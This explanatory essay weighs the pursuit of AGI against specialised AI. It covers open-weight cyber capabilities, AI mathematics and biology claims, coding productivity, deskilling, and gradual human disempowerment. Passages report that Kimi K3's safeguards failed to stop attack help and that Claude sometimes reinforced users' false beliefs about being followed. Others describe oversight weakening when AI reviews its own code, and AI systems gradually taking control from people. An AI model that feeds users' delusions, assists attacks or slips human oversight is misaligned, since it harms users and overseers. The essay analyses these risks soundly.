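Their reasoning still holds, but their findings about cybersecurity are out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI described how GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to attack versions that did not yet have them. A fix shows an expert where the old version was weak. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but a cheap model that does it quickly leaves users less time to update the browser.

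Other tests show how much the risk depends on the task. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on, among other things, 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the most capable closed models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. K3 therefore added little to the danger of that kind of attack. But according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the best open-weight model so far on these cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

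The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which attackers normally cannot do. A closed model may be much more capable than K3 and still be less useful to a criminal, because its developer blocks harmful requests. Comparing the models' abilities can therefore understate the marginal risk of the open one, though by less if criminals can easily get past the closed model's safeguards.

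Biology raises a similar problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving problems in laboratory work. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that a model could tell people much more than a search engine could. There is less reason to doubt that now, although making a dangerous pathogen still requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

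Comparing each new open model only with the last one can also hide a growing risk. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without open models, and each new open model adds two percentage points. The developer of the tenth model can truthfully say that it adds only two points, yet the ten releases together have tripled the attackers' success rate to 30%. Kapoor and his co-authors avoid this problem by using the risk without any open models as their baseline.

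#### Defenders and delay

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, arguing that attackers can change their methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since a software company with a good security team is much better placed than a hospital running old equipment.

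The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before an open model of similar ability appears. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. If open models can find the same weaknesses a few months later, even slow organisations will have to upgrade within those months.

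A deliberate delay could lengthen that period. Meta published a version of Muse Spark's weights about six months after it first offered the model as a closed service. A developer could use such a delay to watch for misuse and warn the makers of vulnerable software, and researchers would still get the weights eventually. Some dangers last longer than six months, and the developer would have to keep the weights private in those cases.

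Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders little extra time if a competitor has already published a model that can do the same damage. Moonshot, for example, planned to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models reportedly does not cover open ones.

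## Does aiming at generality produce more than aiming at specific problems?

The disputes over limiting AGI and publishing open models matter more if pursuing generality produces results that narrower research would not. Supporters of AGI expect one general system to solve more problems than a collection of specialised ones, while critics such as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect a field with many specific goals to do better. Both sides can cite impressive results, but outsiders have checked some far more thoroughly than others.

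### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand how the protein works. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain.

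In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers. The assessors do not know whose predictions they are scoring. AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Few results in AI have been tested so strictly by independent assessors. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that change shape as they work.

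Conventional weather forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The forecasting model GraphCast instead learned from 39 years of past weather, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared GraphCast with the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time they tested.

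Scoring forecasts by average squared error favours cautious ones. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, forecasting half a storm for each gives a smaller average error than forecasting a full storm for one, even though neither town will get half a storm. Models trained to minimise this error can therefore understate extreme weather. The European Centre has since run GraphCast and published the forecasts, and in February 2025 it put its own machine-learning model into regular service. GraphCast still depends on conventional systems for the estimate of current weather that it starts from.

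### Mathematics

The best evidence for general-purpose models comes from mathematics. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems whose answers a computer can check, and the best model at the time solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

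The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. The errors may have hidden some early successes, but they cannot explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the sound problems. A more serious reservation is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems.

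Open problems avoid this difficulty, since they have no known answers to leak. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If each group represents one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

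Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them, which is slow and sometimes unpleasant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

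OpenAI itself found one such error, a wrong sign that invalidated an argument used in three manuscripts. It withdrew all three the day after the release and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and the independent panel it consulted on the release has not endorsed the results (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The release is good evidence that a model can solve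 many open problems cheaply, but it will take longer to establish how much mathematics has gained from it.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November has been checked much more rigorously. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations ran several independent checking programs, two of which are formally proven not to accept an incorrect argument. They also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors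 (Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)).

There is therefore little doubt that the proof is correct, but James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, Zvi reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, but it will consider an award only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

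The proof also had a human author, Levent Alpöge, who worked with Claude for about six weeks. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The result shows what a general-purpose model can do with an expert directing it. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI. If that draft survives checking, AI will have sped up the result but not been necessary for it.

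Results in mathematics may also make general-purpose models look more capable than they are. A computer can check the answers, so developers can give a model unlimited practice with reliable rewards, as they can in programming. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both the OpenAI and the Anthropic results came from internal models, and outsiders cannot tell how much of their training aimed at mathematics. If much of it did, the results are partly a success for pursuing a specific goal.

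### The disputed enzyme

Biology is a harder test, because nobody can check a discovery by running a program. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, which they narrowed to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. CRISPR has a similar pattern, so Amodei suggested that the system might lead to a new way of editing genes.

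Nobody has yet established what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work (NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*).

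Mestre and Anthropic could both be right. If so, Claude found in a day, from a general instruction, something that specialists already thought worth years of study. That would be impressive as a search but would have added little to what the specialists knew. If Mestre's findings were in the training data, even the search would be weak evidence of ability. An independent audit of that data could help settle this. Until it is settled, the claim should not be ranked with AlphaFold or the Riemann proof.

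### From writing code to using software

A system can be very capable without changing much outside the laboratory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gap between capability and effect in software, where people already use general-purpose models heavily. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

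The main measure of activity was the commit, a saved set of changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that people can install, by only 30%.

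| Stage of development | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Requests to merge changes | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights,

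output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If code rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the researchers saw a moderate increase in new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that downloads and reviews showed no matching rise. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

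Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make it look more effective than it is. To test this, the researchers looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI. Its adopters became about 23% more active in the long run, compared with 109% for adopters of agents that work alongside developers.

The results of other measurements depend on what researchers count. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that public commits credited to AI tools reached 16.46 million in September 2026, almost 20 times the number a year earlier. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) followed open-source projects instead of individual developers and found no reliable jump in commits after the projects adopted AI. Both findings can be true if developers spread their extra work over more projects.

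Supporters of AGI could argue that the bottleneck is a reason to pursue more generality, because an agent that also reviewed, tested and released software would remove it. That may happen, since the effect of Anthropic's coding agent grew when a better model came out in late 2025. But a specialised reviewing tool might also remove the bottleneck.

Specialised systems also run into bottlenecks. AlphaFold had more than two million users by 2024, but predicting a protein's shape is only one step towards developing a drug. GraphCast was easier to apply because existing forecasting services could use its output directly. Developers who start from a specific problem usually know who needs the answer, an advantage that benchmark scores do not measure.

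### The cost of one approach

If the pursuit of AGI draws researchers towards one kind of system, its cost includes whatever the neglected approaches would have produced. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos looked for such narrowing in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020). They sorted AI papers by topic and measured how diverse the topics were. A common index for this purpose, Rao–Stirling diversity, is

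Σ *d*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of papers on topic *i*, *d*ᵢⱼ is how different topics *i* and *j* are, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different topics. Four completely different topics with a quarter of the papers each score 0.75. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the score falls to 0.48. Four variations on the same method, with a difference of only 0.2 between them, score 0.15 even when the papers divide evenly.

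Klinger and his co-authors found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in the years before 2020, although the field was growing fast. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than purely academic work. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on health applications and social consequences. Stagnation is a milder finding than the paper's title suggests, and the data end before ChatGPT made language models the centre of the field.

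Later studies measured other kinds of narrowing. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues (2021) found that researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets, many of them from a handful of elite institutions. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million scientific papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. Many of the tools in their sample were specialised, so giving up AGI as a goal would not by itself prevent this kind of narrowing.

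In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet claimed that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that the excitement over language models had taken attention and money away from other approaches.

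The figure is a guess, because nobody can observe what the field would have discovered without ChatGPT. The boom also brought money and people into AI that might never have come otherwise. Language models have improved much more since 2024 than they should have if they were a dead end, as their scores on Chollet's own ARC puzzles show. But today's systems add long reasoning, search and automatic checking to a language model, which is closer to the mixed approach he favoured, and starting on those additions earlier might have helped. Chollet objects to the route the field took but still wants it to reach AGI, so even a ten-year setback would be an argument against concentrating on one method rather than against pursuing AGI.

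### Why the results do not isolate the goal

Counting successes on each side would be misleading, because DeepMind, which was founded to build general intelligence, produced both of the specialised examples, AlphaFold and GraphCast, while pursuing that goal. This history is consistent with a supporter's argument that the larger aim attracted the people and money behind them. It is also consistent with a critic's reply that the company did some of its most useful work when it chose a specific problem.

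The technologies overlap as well. AlphaFold uses attention, a method for working out which parts of an input bear on one another. Researchers first developed it for translation, and today's language models use it too. General-purpose models in turn rely on specialised tools. Nobody could have trusted Alpöge's proof so soon without Lean to check it, and the proof builds on Mathlib, a library made only for mathematics. Claude's search for enzymes needed databases that biologists had filled over many years.

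Spending also differs enormously, though it is hard to decide which costs to count. The final version of AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 of Google's processor cores, far less computing than leading general-purpose models use. But it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. At $100,000 each, a common estimate, those structures cost about $17 billion. A field without such a collection could not repeat AlphaFold's success for the price of the computing alone.

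Developers of general-purpose models rarely report what their failures cost. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results and put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many attempts had failed. If 9% of attempts succeeded, as in the October release, and failures cost as much as successes, each result would have cost up to about $22,000, which is still cheap. This figure excludes the cost of building the model, which the developer spreads over the model's other uses.

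### A comparison at equal cost

That spreading of costs is the economic case for generality, and its strength depends on how many problems the system attempts and how often it succeeds. Suppose a general system costs $1 billion to build and $1 million to apply to each problem, while a specialised system costs $20 million per problem. The general system becomes cheaper from the 53rd problem. If it solves only 10% of the problems it attempts and the specialised systems solve half, each specialised solution costs $40 million, and the general system matches that only after about 333 attempts. With 4,000 problems, as in OpenAI's release, the general system would cost $12.5 million per solution. Those problems were all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, though, and the calculation assumes that one system can keep the same success rate across whatever fields the funder cares about.

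A fair experiment would measure these numbers instead of assuming them. A funder would recruit research groups of similar quality and give each the same total budget for staff, data, computing and failed attempts. All the groups would start with the same published methods, open-weight model and tools. The funder would then randomly assign half the groups to try to improve the model's general ability and the other half to work on a few named problems each.

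Independent specialists would choose the test problems from several fields, including some that need laboratory work, because mathematics alone would favour whichever approach benefits most from automatic checking. The groups with specific goals would have to know their problems in advance. The groups aiming at generality would see theirs only after training, and could then spend a fixed part of their budget applying their systems to them. If one side solved half of its problems and the other 30%, 40 problems per side would be too few to rule out luck confidently, but 100 would make luck an unlikely explanation.

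Assessors would count only solutions that outsiders had confirmed, and would return after three years to see who was using them. They should also give both sides extra problems without announcing them in advance. General systems should do much better on these if they are worth their cost. If the specialised groups did as well by adapting what they had built, the main argument for aiming at generality would be much weaker.

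Such a trial would cost billions at full scale, and no leading company has an obvious reason to take part. A public laboratory could run a smaller version by training some copies of one open-weight model broadly and others on single fields, using the same computing power for each. This would test the effect of training on a small model, but not whether the ambition to build AGI attracts talented people or how a company behaves after ten years of pursuing it.

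## What pursuing AGI does to human agency

A general system could solve more problems than any collection of specialised ones and still leave people with less say over their lives. Most supporters of AGI expect it to give people more say. Supporters and critics both appeal to human agency, which is people's ability to make and carry out decisions about their own lives and their society's future, but they often differ on whether they mean individual or collective agency.

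A person's agency depends on their skills and the choices open to them. A society has agency if its members can change the laws and remove the people in charge. Humanity has agency if people can still change course when they dislike where events are heading. A gain at one level can come with a loss at another. For example, someone with an excellent AI assistant might achieve far more each day while living under a government that no longer needs to listen to its citizens.

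Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The researchers think a lost skill matters only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them.

### AGI as a personal tool

Mark Zuckerberg set out the hopeful view in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025. He wants everyone to have an AI that understands their goals and helps them pursue them. He contrasts this with companies that, he says, would automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". Two centuries ago 90% of people farmed to survive. Machines took over most of that work, which freed later generations to do other things, and Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to continue the pattern.

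His August 2026 letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is more specific. Each person would have an agent working around the clock on their health, finances, career and relationships, and a tutor expert in every subject. Zuckerberg writes that his eight-year-old daughter can already make videos in an evening that would once have taken him months. If such tools work, they would be a real gain in personal agency, because people who could never afford a lawyer or a programmer could carry out plans that used to require one.

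Zuckerberg also answers the fear that people will have nothing useful left to do. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for existing jobs. Suppose an hour of computing can replace an hour of an accountant's work. If the computing costs $2, no employer will pay an accountant much more than $2 an hour. If inventors bid the price up to $60, the accountant can still earn almost $60. Accountants therefore keep their incomes only while computing stays expensive, but Sutton based his bitter lesson on the observation that it keeps getting cheaper.

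The number of choices the agent makes also matters. An agent that orders the ingredients for a recipe saves its user time, but one that manages her career, money and friendships makes many of the decisions that shape her life. Meta, which sells advertising, would run that agent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who wants the law to stop AGI, called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and said that controllable tools could bring the benefits instead.

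Zuckerberg expects people with superintelligent tools to keep companies and governments in check. But people also influence those institutions because the institutions depend on them, and AGI could end that dependence.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity might lose control to AI without the sudden takeover that many other accounts involve. This route requires neither a rebellion nor a sudden jump in ability. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company. The other reason is that these systems can't run without people's work and cooperation, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content.

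Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their labour. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI does the work instead, that income goes to whoever owns the AI, or perhaps to AI systems that control their own funds. Companies would still try to please customers who have money, but fewer of those customers would be ordinary people.

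Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea may no longer need healthy people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

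States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers funded by oil revenue need their citizens less, and political scientists have found that such "rentier states" can act more independently of the public. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, makes the same argument in a personal capacity in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). He expects that states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers and to raise revenue from data centres instead of wages.

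Competition drives the replacement. A company or army that keeps people involved in every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

### A tax authority without taxpayers

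An imaginary tax authority shows how the steps fit together. It gives its inspectors an AI system that flags suspicious returns. Fraud falls and honest taxpayers get their refunds sooner. A few years later the inspectors almost always agree with the system, so the authority lets it decide routine cases and stops replacing inspectors who retire. The country saves money, but it has fewer officials who might refuse an order to investigate the government's critics.

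Meanwhile, as companies replace their own staff, the share of government revenue that people supply falls from 80% to 20%, and the profits of highly automated companies supply the rest. If a tenth of taxpayers had refused to pay under the old arrangement, the government would have lost 8% of its revenue. Now it would lose 2%, so it could ignore them for longer. A threat by the big companies to move abroad now puts four times as much revenue at risk.

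Those companies ask for tax rules that their software can apply automatically. The new rules are far longer, because length no longer slows anyone down, and an ordinary person needs an AI system to understand them. Most people hear about the change from AI-written summaries, which accurately describe it as efficient. Finally the government, which once relied on people for money, starts paying an income through the tax authority to those who have lost their jobs and now depend on its support.

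Nobody in this story set out to weaken the public, and each decision solved a real problem. Reversing just one would achieve little. Rehiring the inspectors, for example, wouldn't restore the wages people used to pay tax on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even payments to the unemployed, which are meant to protect people from the economy, make them depend more on a state that has less reason to care about them.

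The example assumes AI becomes good enough at all these jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalls at some essential task, as coding agents so far have at reviewing and releasing software, the people who do that task keep some leverage.

### Votes, property and loyal advisers

One objection is that people would still have the vote. States already look after many people whose work they don't need, including pensioners, who vote in large numbers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out. Protest would also lose its force if AI systems could predict and stop it.

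The objection is still a good one. Kulveit and colleagues show that states serve people partly because they need them, but they don't estimate how much of a state's good behaviour comes from that need. Norway suggests that established institutions can survive an oil windfall. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Norwegians still do most of their country's work and staff its army and courts.

Even if people kept their property and could live on their investments, they could still lose power to AI-run companies. Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Suppose people own half of a country's capital, and AI-run companies that effectively own themselves have the other half. People spend part of their income, so their capital grows by 5% a year, while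 the companies reinvest everything and grow by 20%. After 20 years, people would be 2.7 times richer, but their share of the total would have fallen to about 6%.

The result would be different if people owned the AI companies, because the growth would belong to them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what AI systems may own. But many people have few investments, so ownership would protect them only if governments spread it more widely.

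The most promising objection is that loyal AI advisers could represent people in a world that moves too fast for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose such "delegates" as one remedy. Zuckerberg imagines that justice would be fairer if everybody in court had a superintelligent lawyer. But a client must be able to follow her case, at least in outline, to tell whether her lawyer is serving her. Competition would also favour clients who let their lawyers act without asking first. Delegates could therefore protect people's interests quite well while leaving people less involved in pursuing them.

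Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect such measures mainly to delay the process. Companies will try harder to get round rules that prevent more profit.

### What happened to doctors' skills

Nobody can yet test a forecast about whole societies, but researchers can check whether people who use AI lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

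In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no control group, and differences in the patients or the season may have contributed.

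*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors, found no lasting loss of skill from using AI software. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

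| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the group did about as well after losing it as before. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The evidence on experienced doctors is firmer and makes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size.

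The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That offers little reassurance, because most hospitals will probably keep it, which makes the Polish conditions closer to ordinary practice.

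This software is highly specialised, so giving up AGI as a goal wouldn't prevent this kind of loss. But a more general system can affect more skills. A doctor who relies on a polyp detector still has to interpret symptoms and advise patients. If she relied on one model for all three tasks, she would have fewer skills left to practise.

### When people defer to Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They asked whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on the user's values. To protect privacy, Claude rated the conversations, using a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation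 test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, which is a lenient standard with so few levels.

The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that secret agents were following them. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of this kind daily at the 0.076% rate. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

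Most of these figures describe potential harm, because researchers who read a single conversation usually can't see what happened next. They found signs of actual harm less often. Users appeared to have acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't tell the chatbot. The study also doesn't compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or search engines, which mislead people too.

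Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average. This is the study's most worrying result, because developers train their models on users' ratings. A company that trained only on approval could unintentionally make its model more disempowering, and a competitor that refused to do this might lose users. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same kind of pressure to operate on whole economies. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know whether the models, the users or both had changed.

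Anthropic later followed 2,000 of its users for six months. Their sense of their own capabilities declined slightly, especially among young adults, according to Zvi. There was no clear link between how much people used Claude and their wellbeing, but those who saw AI as extending their abilities tended to report higher wellbeing than those who felt resigned to using it. The study was observational, so it can't show that Claude caused the decline, but it gives some reason to doubt that access to a powerful assistant automatically makes people feel more capable.

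### Claude's share of Anthropic's own work

Anthropic shows how much work a company can delegate to AI. It stated in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 and that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

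This figure comes from the company itself, in a document meant for investors, and it measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. People can direct a project without writing its code, but supervision becomes harder as the volume of code grows. If Anthropic's engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added nine times that amount, the same reviewers would have a tenth of the time for each line. They could keep up by using Claude to review Claude's code, but they would then know the process they oversee mostly through Claude's own reports.

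Dario Amodei accepts that this process needs limits. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", though he didn't specify how much autonomy would be too much.

### The November 2026 dispute over handover

These questions became a public dispute in November 2026. Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Then, on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

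Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that both men were responding to a view common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. This doesn't show how many employees agree or which decisions they would hand over. Mills also described an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that called Anthropic's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but a single slide doesn't establish what the company believes now.

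Mills had firmer evidence about Amodei, who had spoken on the record. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

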